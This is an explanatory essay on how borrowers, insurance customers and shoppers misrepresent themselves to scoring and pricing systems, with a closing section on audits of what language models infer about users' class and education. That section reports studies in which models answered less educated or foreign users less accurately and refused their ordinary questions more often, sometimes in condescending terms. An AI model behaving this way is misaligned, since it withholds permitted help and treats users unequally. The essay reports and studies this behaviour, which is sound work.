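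False information could also enter after the borrower had signed. *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* describes how, when banks bundled mortgages into securities for investors, the underwriters who organised the sale collected and certified information about the loans. Mian and Sufi cite two studies of such loans that found misrepresentation in about 10% and 30% of them. The studies checked details such as whether the owner lived in the house, whether there was a second mortgage, and whether someone had inflated the property's value. The percentages don't measure how many borrowers lied about their income.

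Misrepresentation also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection* (2016) found that most of the extra risk in undocumented loans came from borrowers who could have documented their income but chose not to. Regulators later all but eliminated these loans. The study concludes that this would deny credit to some self-employed people, the group for whom undocumented loans had made the most sense.

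### Borrowing someone else's credit history

Some people improve their credit score without making any false statement. An American cardholder can add an *authorised user*, who may use the card but is not legally responsible for the debt. The card's full history then usually appears in that person's credit file, including years before they joined. Some people pay to join a stranger's well-managed account just to get this history, a practice called *piggybacking*. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, describe companies that began arranging this in 2007. The buyer never receives the card or its number, and the cardholder receives part of the fee.

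The loophole came from an attempt to make credit fairer. In the 1970s, married women complained that lenders refused them credit because the couple's accounts were in the husband's name. The Federal Reserve responded with a rule, Regulation B, that required lenders to report and consider the history of accounts on which a spouse was an authorised user. Lenders generally reported all authorised users without saying which were spouses, so credit-scoring companies had to treat spouses and strangers alike.

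Avery and colleagues examined about 300,000 credit records from 2003 and 2004. More than a third of the people with enough information on file for a score had at least one authorised-user account. The share among black people was 19.9%. A young person whose parents have an old, well-managed card can get the benefit of such an account for free, while someone without such relatives would have to buy it.

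The records predate the piggybacking companies, so the researchers simulated what would happen if people joined a good account. Those with few accounts or a short credit history stood to gain most. Some of them would have repaid reliably and so would not have misled lenders, but a short file contains little evidence of who would repay, and the borrowed history adds no information about this.

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight. A rival, VantageScore, did not count them at all. These responses resemble the lower weights that Frankel and Kartik recommend for cues people can fake. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their own scoring model without these accounts, most people's scores changed little, but the model predicted repayment slightly less well. Genuine authorised users' other accounts also tended to show that they were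 good borrowers, so removing the cue discarded some accurate information about them.

### When borrowers learn which cues count

The cues that the German furniture shop used are easier to change than a credit history. Berg and colleagues found that customers whose email address contained their own name were 30% less likely to default, but anyone can set up such an address in a few minutes. Customers who arrived from a price comparison site defaulted about half as often as those who clicked on a search advertisement. A customer who knew this could visit the comparison site first.

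Borrowers may adapt, a risk that Berg and colleagues relate to the *Lucas critique*, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in past behaviour may break down once someone bases a policy on them. People can also manage their credit bureau score, but that usually involves prudent financial behaviour such as paying bills on time, whereas changing an email address doesn't improve their ability to pay.

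The shop began using the cues on 19 October 2015, and the main data run from that day to the end of 2016. The cues predicted default well even while the shop was acting on them, so few customers can have been gaming them effectively, probably because few knew about them. This is reassuring about secret rules, but it doesn't show whether the cues would still predict default if the rules were public. The Nairobi experiment, which imitated lending apps, comes closer to testing what happens when borrowers learn the formula.

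People without a credit history could lose the most if these cues stopped working. About 6% of the shop's customers had no credit bureau score. Given one such customer who defaulted and one who didn't, the cues could identify the defaulter 72.2% of the time, slightly more often than among customers with a score. Without the cues, the shop could still use bureau scores for most people, but it would have little other information about this group and might refuse them all. Berg and colleagues suggest that such cues could help some of the world's two billion adults without access to formal finance, though they warn against assuming that results from Germany apply in poorer countries.

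Other companies, including several in poorer countries, used similar information. Branch, which lends through an app in Africa, looked at grammar and punctuation in text messages and the times of phone calls. LenddoEFL, a credit scoring company, used information such as how people filled in forms and their phone's battery life. Companies usually don't disclose what information they use, but in 2018 the British car insurer Admiral admitted that it charged more to drivers with Hotmail addresses. It had found that users of some email providers had more accidents. Any driver who read the news could then avoid the surcharge by using another address, without driving more safely.

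### False answers and altered cues in law

The law treats these kinds of behaviour differently. If Marta writes a false salary on a bank's loan form, she has answered a direct question untruthfully. Under Section 1014 of the US federal criminal code, it is a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's decision on a loan. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Wells* (1997) that prosecutors need not prove the statement was important to the decision.

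A smoker who applies for life insurance as a non-smoker pays less, but the law may let the insurer later cancel the policy as if it had never existed. The customer may discover this only when she needs the money. In the United States, an insurer can generally cancel a policy this way only if the false statement mattered to its decision, though the details vary by state.

Under Britain's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, an insurer can refuse every claim if a customer gave a false answer deliberately or recklessly. If the customer was only careless, the insurer's remedy depends on what it would have done with the correct information. For example, if a driver carelessly gives the wrong address and pays £400 for a policy that should have cost £600, the insurer can reduce a £3,000 claim to £2,000, because she paid two-thirds of the correct premium.

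The same act ended consumers' duty to volunteer facts that the insurer had not asked about. Someone who switches from Hotmail to another provider has not answered any question falsely, and neither has Marta when she borrows a laptop or types her name with capitals. She could still be committing fraud if she forged phone records or planned never to repay.

Piggybacking is a more borderline case. The account in the credit file is real, and the person is an authorised user of it, but the arrangement exists to mislead a lender. ProSight, a trade body for the finance industry, considers it "not technically illegal" but says it is often a form of deliberate fraud. By 2010, the Federal Trade Commission had taken no action against the companies that sold it, according to Avery and colleagues.

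In the economic models' terms, the law raises the manipulation cost of a false answer but usually not of an altered cue. A lender that asks for an applicant's income can threaten her with consequences if she lies, but one that guesses it from her phone must rely on the cue being obscure or expensive to change.

### Lies that leave no trace

Failed attempts to mislead a company are often missing from the data. Jiang and colleagues had records only of loans the bank funded, so an applicant who exaggerated her income and was refused does not appear. The furniture shop's data leave out people who could not pay by invoice. Records of approved customers therefore cannot show how many people try to mislead a company or how often they succeed.

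Successful deception is even harder to find. If a borrower exaggerates her salary but repays on time, the lender has no reason to recheck her application. Suppose 200 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers exaggerated, and 40 of them default, as do 80 of the 800 honest borrowers. If the lender investigates only defaults, it finds 40 liars and misses the other 160. Because every liar it finds has defaulted, it may conclude that lying always leads to default, though only 20% of the liars default.

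Jiang and colleagues avoided this error because they estimated exaggeration from all the undocumented loans, including those that borrowers repaid. But they had to treat the documented incomes as true. If some of those incomes were also backed by altered tax forms, like the ones at Ameriquest, the real exaggeration was larger than 28.7%. Piggybacking is even harder to count, because an account someone has paid to join looks the same in a credit file as one a parent has shared.

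A false address can be hard to spot in car insurance. Jin and Vasserman explain that American insurers multiply a base price by factors for the driver, the car and the location, and check this information against public and industry databases. A driver who gets post at a relative's house in a safer area might still pass this check.

In a hypothetical suburb, 1,000 drivers each cost their insurer $400 a year in claims. Fifty city drivers, who cost $800 each, falsely register their cars there, which raises the average cost per driver registered in the suburb to $419. If the insurer sets premiums to match, each city driver saves $381 a year, as long as the insurer never investigates a claim, and each honest driver pays $19 more. The insurer still covers its costs, and from its records, the suburb's drivers appear only to have slightly more accidents than before.

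## Audits and user reports on online prices, search results and feeds

Marta cannot see the fare a travel site would have shown somebody else, so she does not know whether its guess about her makes her pay more. Researchers can find out with an *audit*, an outside test that compares matched accounts to see what a system changes. They have found many cases of people seeing different prices for the same thing, but much less evidence that sellers set those prices by guessing shoppers' traits.

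### How an audit works

If an auditor searches a travel site once from an iPhone and once from an Android phone, a higher fare on the iPhone is only weak evidence that the site charges iPhone users more. Fares change quickly, and a large site's data centres sometimes return different fares for the same search. The site may also be running an *A/B test*, in which a company shows randomly chosen visitors different versions of a page to see which version sells more.

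Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) dealt with this problem in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* by adding a duplicate search. In the phone example, the auditor would send three searches at once, two from identical Android phones and one from an iPhone. If 4% of fares differed between the two Android phones, and 10% differed between the iPhone and the Androids, the device would account for about six percentage points. She still couldn't tell whether the phone caused any particular difference, so she would repeat the test over many searches and days and report the overall rate.

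Auditors recruit real people to measure how often results differ from person to person in everyday use. Real people's histories vary in too many ways for auditors to tell what causes the differences, so they then create fake accounts that are identical except for one attribute.

### Search results in 2012 and 2013

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues extended an audit they had published in 2013. They had 200 Google users and 100 Bing users run 80 searches each, and two fresh accounts repeated every search at the same time. After allowing for differences between the fresh accounts' results, they attributed differences in 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalisation. The top results differed less than the lower ones.

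They then made fake accounts to find the cause. Each ran the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. Some accounts also imitated a particular group. For example, one visited websites popular with people who earned more than $150,000 a year, and others behaved like people without a college education. None of this measurably changed the results, and neither did the browser, the operating system, or the age and gender on the account. The results changed only with whether the user had logged in and where the computer seemed to be. On Google, searches from two American states typically differed by about one result in ten.

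Some accounts searched for news on Google 24 times a day and always clicked on the same news site, but after a month Google ranked that site no higher for them than for an account that clicked on nothing. The previous search did affect results. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters saw results about its Hawaiian shops, but the effect disappeared after ten minutes.

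A person who wanted Google to think she was rich would therefore have gained nothing by searching for luxury goods. *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (2019) reviews other audits from that period, which also found that location was an important influence. These findings are now old and concern lists of links, not the AI-written answers that search engines have since added. Hannák and colleagues warned that their results might hold only for a short time.

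### Shopping sites in 2014

In the shopping audit, Hannak and colleagues tested ten general retailers and six travel sites for price discrimination and price steering. *Price discrimination* means showing people different prices for the same product. *Price steering* means showing some people more expensive products, or placing those products higher on the page. The tests used 100 real users each for retail goods, hotels and rental cars.

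On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. Differences were more common on Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites, and some were large. One participant saw a hotel room for $633 that was listed at $565 in both fresh browsers. On every site where more than 0.5% of prices differed, prices were higher on average for the real users than in the fresh browsers.

Fake accounts revealed some of the causes:

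| Site | What changed | What caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaptickets, Orbitz | Lower prices for some hotels | Logging in as a member |
| Expedia, Hotels.com | More expensive hotels for some users | Random assignment in an A/B test |
| Home Depot, Travelocity | Different search results | Using a mobile device |
| Priceline | Different results in a different order | Past clicks and bookings |

The Priceline test comes closest to what Marta might try. Every night for a week, some accounts clicked on or booked the cheapest hotel and others the most expensive. The thrifty bookings averaged $108 a night and the extravagant ones $329. The accounts then saw different results, but Northeastern University's *Study* (2014) reports that the new order had nothing to do with price, so a week of pretending to be thrifty did not bring up cheaper rooms.

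Hiding could even cost money. A traveller who browsed Orbitz without logging in, hoping to avoid a profile, would have missed the members' discount.

The audit does not rule out some trait-based pricing. Several participants saw unusual prices on more than one site, which suggests that the sites were responding to something these people had in common, but the researchers could not identify it. They also did not test location or create accounts that imitated different income groups. Sellers did sometimes use such cues. Orbitz, for example, had earlier ranked more expensive hotels higher for Mac users in some locations, though it stopped after a month.

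### Groceries with several prices

The best-known recent audit examined prices on Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. Two campaign groups and the magazine Consumer Reports recruited 437 volunteers in four cities (Groundwork Collaborative, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2025). The volunteers added the same items from the same shop to their baskets at the same time and took screenshots (Gardner and Gedye, *Same Cart Different Price*, presentation, 2026). The researchers analysed 193 of the submissions, from Safeway and Target stores (Groundwork Collaborative, *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games*). About 74% of the items had more than one price.

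Instacart replied that it had assigned the prices at random and never used personal, demographic or behavioural information to set them, and that Consumer Reports had found no evidence to the contrary. Within two weeks of publication it stopped supporting tests of item prices, as Fortune (2025) reported. It still lets shops and food brands test different promotions and discounts on customers, according to Consumer Reports.

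Because everyone shopped at the same time, the audit is strong evidence that people saw different prices, but it can't show whether the prices depended on who they were. For that, the researchers would have to compare groups, such as 100 shoppers from rich postcodes and 100 from poor ones. The results would fit Instacart's explanation if about half of each group saw the higher price, but not if 70 of the rich shoppers and 30 of the poor ones did.

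If prices vary at random rather than by shoppers' traits, a shopper who pretends to be poor by switching to an old phone may well see a lower price, but only because she has been given a new random price. The pretense doesn't make a lower price more likely.

### What official inquiries have established

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) based its January 2025 findings on six companies that sell pricing tools. Together they had at least 250 clients, including grocery, clothing and hardware shops. Some tools set prices for whole stores, while others could estimate how sensitive an individual customer was to price. Several of the companies said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%.

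The staff gave a hypothetical example of a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to people who seem likely to stop shopping there. They also suggested that a shop could treat sorting products from cheapest to most expensive as a sign that a shopper has limited means. These examples show what the tools could do, but not how often shops use them that way. Some of the companies disputed that their products set individual prices at all.

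The FTC's commissioners had voted 3–2 to publish these early findings. Andrew Ferguson, who opposed publication, became chair and closed the public comment period more than two months early, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Another firm, Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2025), noted that he had promised a complete report. In August 2026, the FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) still described the extent of the practice as "not well understood" and its effects on consumers as unclear.

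Campaigners are more certain. In *Your Data, Their Profit*, Owens (2026) told a US Senate subcommittee that booking sites had listed a New York hotel room for more than $800 a night to users in San Francisco and $318 to users in Kansas City. Her other examples include higher charges for Tinder users over 30 and a fridge that a 2012 newspaper investigation found cost $50 more in some cities than in Chicago and Los Angeles. Most of her cases come from other people's reports, and several are more than ten years old. Without duplicate searches from each city, the hotel comparison can't rule out an A/B test as the reason for the price difference.

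The hotel case, if it holds up, concerns location, which was also the strongest influence on search results. Location partly indicates income, since San Francisco is richer than Kansas City. But a shop may also charge more in a city because it has fewer competitors there, without inferring anything about the customer.

### The tricks people use

Shoppers are already trying to influence the prices they see, without waiting for the evidence. The Mozilla Foundation describes people who use private browsing, mask their email addresses, or connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. Some leave items in a basket for more than 48 hours or browse a shop's cheapest products to suggest that they won't pay more. In China, people clear their *cookies*, the small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, and search from cheap Android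 phones, according to Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026).

Clearing cookies and browsing privately withhold information, while using a VPN or a borrowed phone changes a cue. An abandoned basket is a false cue only if the shopper would have bought the items anyway.

Abandoning a basket has the most plausible mechanism, because pricing tools track abandoned baskets and can direct discounts to hesitant customers. It is also harder to fake than a complaint, since the shopper has to wait and may lose the item. Deleting an app works similarly when the seller openly favours newcomers. Wan reports in *Savvy young men snag the best deals by outsmarting the algorithms* that users in China who uninstall an app and reinstall it a few days later can receive a substantial bonus. Takeaway platforms there start customers on discounts of 12 or 13 yuan, which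 fall to 6 or 7 yuan once they order regularly.

Using several devices can help people by giving them more chances at a good result, without misleading the system about their traits. One woman in Florida told the Mozilla Foundation that, when she tried to buy concert tickets, Ticketmaster put her at the front of the queue on one device and about 30,000 places back on another, over the same internet connection. If a queue assigns 60,000 places at random, someone with one device will on average get place 30,000, while the best place of someone with five will on average be about 10,000.

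### Complaining about fares in China

Some Chinese travellers report trying to get cheaper fares by appearing unwilling to pay. In *China's Lunar New Year travellers try to outsmart algorithms for cheaper fares*, Feng describes Lan He, who wanted to fly from Kunming to her parents' home in Jiangxi province for the holiday. The ticket cost 1,200 yuan. She wrote a series of social media posts saying that fares were too high and she would not go, and she named four travel apps she threatened to uninstall. Five days later, the ticket cost less than 500 yuan (about $68). Wan describes another traveller who complained repeatedly and saw a fare drop from 4,309 yuan to 1,903.

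Several travel platforms told Chinese media that fares depend on many variables and that nobody knows whether the complaints caused the drop. The four companies Lan named did not answer Feng's questions.

The platforms are right about the evidence, though they have an interest in saying this. Lan knows what the fare was before and after her posts, but not what it would have been after five days of silence, and airlines often change their fares in that time. To find out, she would need a friend with a similar account to search for the same flight at the same times without complaining. She would also need a second silent friend, to see how much two silent accounts differ, and would have to repeat the test on many flights.

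The stories that spread are also a biased sample. Suppose 10,000 people complain online about their fares, and 2% of those fares fall by half over the next five days for ordinary reasons. Complaining will seem to have worked for 200 people. Some of them will share their stories, while those whose fares rose have little to report.

The trick is also doubtful because a travel company would have to find the posts, connect them with the right customer and believe them. Anyone can complain, so if complaints reliably halved fares, everyone would do it and the company would soon ignore them, much as discounts disappear in models of strategic buyers when it is easy to disguise oneself. Hannak and colleagues also cite a study that found no price discrimination on 25 major airlines' websites, though it is old and did not cover travel apps in China.

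Guo Ru, a product manager at a large Chinese internet company, suggested on social media that users keep a phrase such as "the fare is too expensive; I'd rather not go" copied on their phones. But she told Sixth Tone that airlines often set the fares themselves, and that comments on unrelated platforms usually make little difference. She said most platforms choose which products to recommend based on what they estimate a user will tolerate, but don't change the price of each product. A traveller who seemed poor would then see cheaper flights near the top of the list, but each flight would cost the same as before.

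Chinese customers' suspicions may still have some basis. In 2020, a customer named Hu, who had high-level membership with Trip.com, paid nearly 2,900 yuan for a hotel room through the company and found at checkout that the hotel's invoice listed it at under 1,400 yuan. A court ordered Trip.com to pay her almost 4,800 yuan, and people often cite the ruling as the first in China to recognise price discrimination based on customer data. Unlike Lan, Hu had a document to compare her price with. But the invoice does not show what Trip.com would have charged a new customer, so it is better evidence of an overcharge than of a price based on her traits.

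### Training a feed

People can influence a video feed more directly than a price. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users. Nearly 60% said they took steps to shape what the app would show them later. About 21% deliberately watched things they wanted to see more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar buttons.

Some of this behaviour gives the app false cues. One person pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they did not enjoy, to get away from darker material. Another watched videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they were boring, and skipped anything from the "wrong" one. Others hid their interests. A hiker followed no hiking accounts, so TikTok did not detect the hobby, and a retail worker avoided videos about retail because they did not want to think about work.

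The survey recorded what people believe they are doing but didn't test whether it works. One user described clicking on the same thing several times and then searching for it, but said, "I don't know if that actually works but it seems to." The respondents were paid online workers, mostly aged 30 to 59, and so older than typical TikTok users. Still, music listeners reported similar habits to Cen and colleagues, so the behavior is probably not specific to one app.

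Haupt and colleagues' model assumes that the recommendation system is designed only to please these users, so its goal matches theirs. Even then, they may have to give up some enjoyment to game it. For example, a user might like both football, which most users enjoy, and folk dancing, which few do. If she watches football, the app may classify her as a typical user and stop showing her folk dancing. To prevent this, she skips football videos she would have enjoyed and sits through folk dancing videos she finds dull. People with common tastes have less need to do this.

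Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms could promise not to draw conclusions from videos that nearly everyone likes, so a user could watch football without affecting what the platform infers about her. A private mode would also let people watch videos without shaping their feeds, and about 30% of respondents said they would use TikTok differently if it had one. Some wanted to watch embarrassing videos, while others wanted to explore a passing interest without filling their feeds with it.

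### Decoy searches and clicks

Software can also mislead a system on a person's behalf. TrackMeNot, a browser extension, sends searches the user never made, and AdNauseam clicks on advertisements in the background. Helen Nissenbaum helped create both. In *Obfuscation* (2015), she and Finn Brunton defend such tools as a way to resist for people who cannot refuse to be watched and do not know what companies will do with their data. The book also discusses the objections that obfuscation is dishonest, wastes resources and lets its users benefit from services that depend on other people's honest data.

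Decoy searches are more useful for hiding than for looking like somebody else. Suppose Marta searches for boilers 20 times, and her software adds 200 random searches spread over 100 subjects. Each subject gets about two decoys, so boilers still stand out with about 22 searches. The software would hide her interest better if it searched 20 times for each of nine other expensive products. The search company would then know only that she might want one of ten things. Random decoys still give her some deniability about a single sensitive search, because the software might have made it.

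But even good decoys may not change how the system treats her. Hannák and colleagues in effect tested this by having accounts run 100 searches a day typical of a particular income or education group. Google and Bing showed these accounts the same results as everyone else. Decoys could still have limited what the companies knew about the accounts, which is a reasonable goal in itself, but they would not have improved anyone's search results.

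Random clicks could make a feed worse, since the system would recommend more of whatever the software had clicked on. If the software clicks on advertisements, a small business that pays 50 cents a click loses $50 for every 100 fake clicks, and the company that did the tracking may keep the money.

Some people also try to hide as a group. On the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, members of the "momo army" use the same pink dinosaur as their profile picture, regularly clear their cookies and browse privately. The shared picture makes it harder for other users to tell them apart, but it probably does less to hide them from the platform, which can still distinguish their accounts.

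### Rules on disclosing personalised prices

In January 2026, Chinese agencies announced rules that forbid platforms from using data profiling to offer different users different prices. The rules go beyond requiring disclosure, but their limits are unclear. Before they were announced, Zhu Wei, a law professor quoted by Wan, said that Chinese law did not treat subsidies for new customers as price discrimination. Guo expects platforms to keep one listed price and give larger coupons to new users than to existing ones.

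In 2025, New York passed a law requiring many sellers to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Other states are also focusing on personalized pricing, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). By March 2026, members of the U.S. Congress had introduced several bills on the subject, including two that would ban the practice, but none had become law, according to WilmerHale's *Personalized Pricing* (2026).

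Under the FTC's August 2026 proposal, sellers would give more detail than New York's disclosure sentence does. Where buyers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same price, a seller should say that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. A seller could comply by explaining that it used the customer's earlier purchases through the same account to estimate what she would pay. The FTC says it has no power to ban personalised pricing outright, and its proposed statement would not be binding.

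The proposal is based on the assumption that informed shoppers can protect themselves by using a VPN or private browsing, going to another shop, or not buying. Marta can learn from New York's sentence that she may have a reason to do these things, but not which cue to change or whether she is paying more or less than other people. If she is getting a discount, hiding her data will raise her price.

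The FTC's version at least identifies the data used. If a shop says that it used a shopper's past purchases, she can check the price without logging in. But people given only a general explanation often hide the wrong things, as the experiment on hiding personal facts showed. Exact weights, like those in the Nairobi experiment, would be a better guide, but they would also make gaming easier, and few shoppers would want to study them before a routine purchase.

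Showing a standard price beside the personal one would be more useful. If a notice reads "Standard price $8, your price $9", Marta doesn't have to guess how the algorithm works. She can ask for the standard price or shop elsewhere, without pretending to be someone else. A seller could undermine this by raising the standard price to $12 and giving nearly everyone a discount of a different size. Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) lists this practice as a form of surveillance pricing. To prevent it, the notice would have to state what most customers pay.

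Many consumer groups think disclosure is too weak. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) makes that point in its title, and the privacy group EPIC wants the FTC to treat personalized pricing itself as unfair. They are right that a notice does little for someone who can't shop elsewhere. But disclosure would produce evidence that is now missing, because auditors could count the notices and compare the prices beside them.

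### Is the effort worthwhile?

For most purchases, the audits do not justify much effort to look poorer. Suppose one hotel price in 200 is $68 too high, about the gap in the 2014 example, because of who is looking. A traveller who tries to look poorer for every booking would save an average of 34 cents each time, provided the trick works. If one price in 20 were affected, she would save an average of $3.40.

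Comparing prices is a better use of Marta's time than posting complaints for five days, which takes longer and isn't supported by good evidence. Before an expensive purchase, she can check the item's price while logged in, while logged out and on a second site. This takes a few minutes and shows price differences whether they come from random tests, members' discounts or her location.

This judgement could change because the controlled audits that varied one attribute at a time are more than ten years old, and sellers now have better tools. Personalised coupons are also harder to audit than prices on a public page. A new audit could settle much of the question by giving matched shopping accounts histories typical of rich or poor shoppers, running duplicates of each account, and recording both the prices and the coupons they receive.

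## Tests of what language models infer about class and education

Language models are easier to audit than shops because a researcher can send a model the same request thousands of times and change only the information about the user. Such tests can estimate what Marta would gain if an assistant inferred that she was richer or better educated than she is.

The results depend on how the assistant learns about the user, and researchers have used three designs. In tests with an *explicit biography*, they put a paragraph about the user before the question, much as saved memory does. In tests with a *stated status*, the user gives a single fact, such as her income. In tests with *cues only*, the model has to infer her background from her wording or choice of topics. The first two designs show what a user could achieve with a false claim, and the third shows what she could achieve by changing her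 style.

Results from one test design may not hold in another. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two small open models. The models were more likely to refuse when users said they were Black and less likely to refuse when the instruction was written in African American English. The study did not cover class, but it shows that stating an identity and writing in a dialect associated with it can have opposite effects.

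### Biographies and wrong answers

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They asked each question both on its own and after a short first-person biography of a user, who had either much or little education and spoke English either natively or as a second language. On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography.

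Those biographies differed in more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote pairs that kept the hobbies and other details the same and changed only the level of education. Claude's share of correct answers was:

| User | Misconceptions | Science |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2% | 95.6% |
| American, highly educated | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| American, less educated | 74.1% | 91.7% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 77.4% | 94.8% |
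| Iranian, less educated | 66.2% | 69.3% |

On these figures, a less educated American who pretended to be highly educated would get about two more correct science answers per hundred questions. If she said nothing about herself, she would get about four more. A less educated Iranian would get about 26 more by pretending, but saying nothing would work at least as well. Priyanshu and colleagues' tests with flights and insurance suggested the same for wealthy users.

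Users have less reason to lie to the other two models. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in these matched pairs. Adding any of the four biographies lowered Llama's science score from 88.7% to between 66% and 77%, and Llama scored lower with the highly educated American's biography than with the less educated American's.

Claude also declined to choose an answer for 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.6% of questions with no biography. The figure for less educated Americans was 3.0%, so low education alone did not cause the difference. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of refusals to less educated users and under 1% of refusals to highly educated users. Claude refused to answer some questions about subjects such as anatomy, drugs and nuclear power for less educated users from Iran or Russia,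 but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

Some of these responses imitated broken English, so Claude may have treated the biography as a character to play rather than a description of someone who wanted help. That would make the test a poorer guide to ordinary conversations, though an assistant could make the same mistake with a paragraph from its saved memory. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training is partly responsible. The people who rate a model's answers may prefer answers that match what they already believe, which could teach the model to give less accurate answers to users who seem to know less.

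### Do newer models still do this?

All three models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of this test on the latest commercial models, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. More recent studies find that models treat users differently by status, but they measure outcomes other than wrong answers.

*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested how four language models explained maths and exam problems to Indian and American students. All four gave more complex explanations to high-income students than to low-income ones. Income produced more significant differences than any other trait, while caste, race and gender made no significant difference in most conditions. Family income is weak evidence of whether a particular student can follow a proof, so the models were using it as a stand-in for ability.

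The largest recent test used only cues. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests for writing help from Chinese-speaking users and had a language model translate them into English of varying quality. They sent 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another model scored each request from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and organisation. For each extra point on one of these qualities, the rating of the response rose by 0.04 to 0.14 on a five-point scale. If the effect is steady, going from the lowest score to the highest on one quality would raise the rating by 0.12 to 0.42.

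Less fluent users still get worse answers, at least from open models and on writing tasks, but this does not show that the models inferred anything about them. A badly organised request is harder to understand, so a model might answer it just as poorly without making any guess about its author. Someone who rewrites such a request is not misrepresenting herself, because she is only clarifying what she wants.

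In the study, spelling mistakes seldom carried over into the responses, but weak vocabulary and poor organisation did. This suggests that a user who wants a better letter would gain more from listing the points it should make than from correcting her spelling. The ratings are rough, since they came from a language model whose scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of human judges.

### Reading the guess inside the model

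An assistant may infer things about a user that its answers don't reveal. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used a *linear probe* to examine the internal activations of three open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B).

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the text into a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses one of these lists. For each possible answer, it multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose the list has only two numbers, 3 and 1. If the weights for "high income" are 2 and −1, its score is 5. If the weights for "low income" are −1 and 2, its score is −1, so the probe picks high income. The researchers found the weights by training the probes on introductions in which users stated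 their status and some in which they did not, so the probes could also answer "no information".

The researchers then constructed 14,000 conversations. In each, a simulated user said hello, sometimes stating an age, gender, race or income, and then asked for advice in six more messages. Some users asked about neutral things, such as bread. Others asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group. For example, one cue for low income was that friends joked about the user being lazy. The researchers called income "socio-economic status" and did not test education.

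When users stated their income and kept to neutral topics, the probe still identified the correct income at the end of the conversation in 92% of cases for OLMo and at least 99% for the other two models.

When users did not state an income, the results varied by model. In Gemma, topics associated with rich people raised the share of "high income" readings from 19% to 66%. In Llama and OLMo, the probe never read a high or low income, regardless of topic. Another test measured which description of the user each model assigned a higher probability, and there stereotyped topics did affect OLMo. How much these models infer about class from hobbies and food therefore depends partly on the measure.

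The most useful conversations for judging misrepresentation are those in which users stated one income and then brought up topics associated with the other. A person who falsely claims to be rich and then chats about her ordinary life would look just like this. The table shows how often the probe still read the stated income at the end:

| Model | Said high income, low-income topics | Said low income, high-income topics |
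|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 94% |
| OLMo 2 | 89% | 50% |

A single sentence stating the user's income usually outweighed six messages of contrary cues. When it did not, the probes for Llama and OLMo showed "no information" rather than the other income group. Only Gemma sometimes switched to the other group, in 17% of the conversations with users who said they had a high income and 10% of those with users who said they had a low one.

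Stereotypes about gender and race were harder to overcome. When white users talked to Gemma about things associated with Asian people, the probe classified them as Asian in 68% of conversations and as white in 32%. Gender stereotypes affected all three models, and Llama's probe classified women who discussed stereotypically male topics as men 39% of the time. This may be because few foods and hobbies suggest an income as strongly as some suggest a gender. These models should therefore retain a user's stated income, true or not, more reliably than her stated gender.

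The probes show what information a model holds, but not how much it affects its advice. The models rarely mentioned income in their answers. The researchers noticed that Llama offered "high-end options" to high-income users and "budget-friendly" ones to low-income users, but their automatic count of group names did not capture this difference.

### Restoring what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes to correct the models, with a technique called *steering*. They multiplied the probe's weights for the user's stated group by a constant and added the results to the model's internal numbers in ten of its layers. In the two-number example, adding the "high income" weights of 2 and −1 to the numbers 3 and 1 gives 5 and 0, which raises the score for high income from 5 to 10.

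Steering worked well when cues contradicted the user's stated group. Across all traits, the stated group became the least surprising description of the user in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. The models' answers also mentioned the stated group more often. The constant that set the steering strength had to be chosen carefully, because steering too strongly produced nonsense.

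Steering towards "no information" worked much less well. The models' answers generally still reflected the stereotyped group, sometimes more often than before. The method can therefore help users who want the model to remember what they said, but not those who want it to stop guessing.

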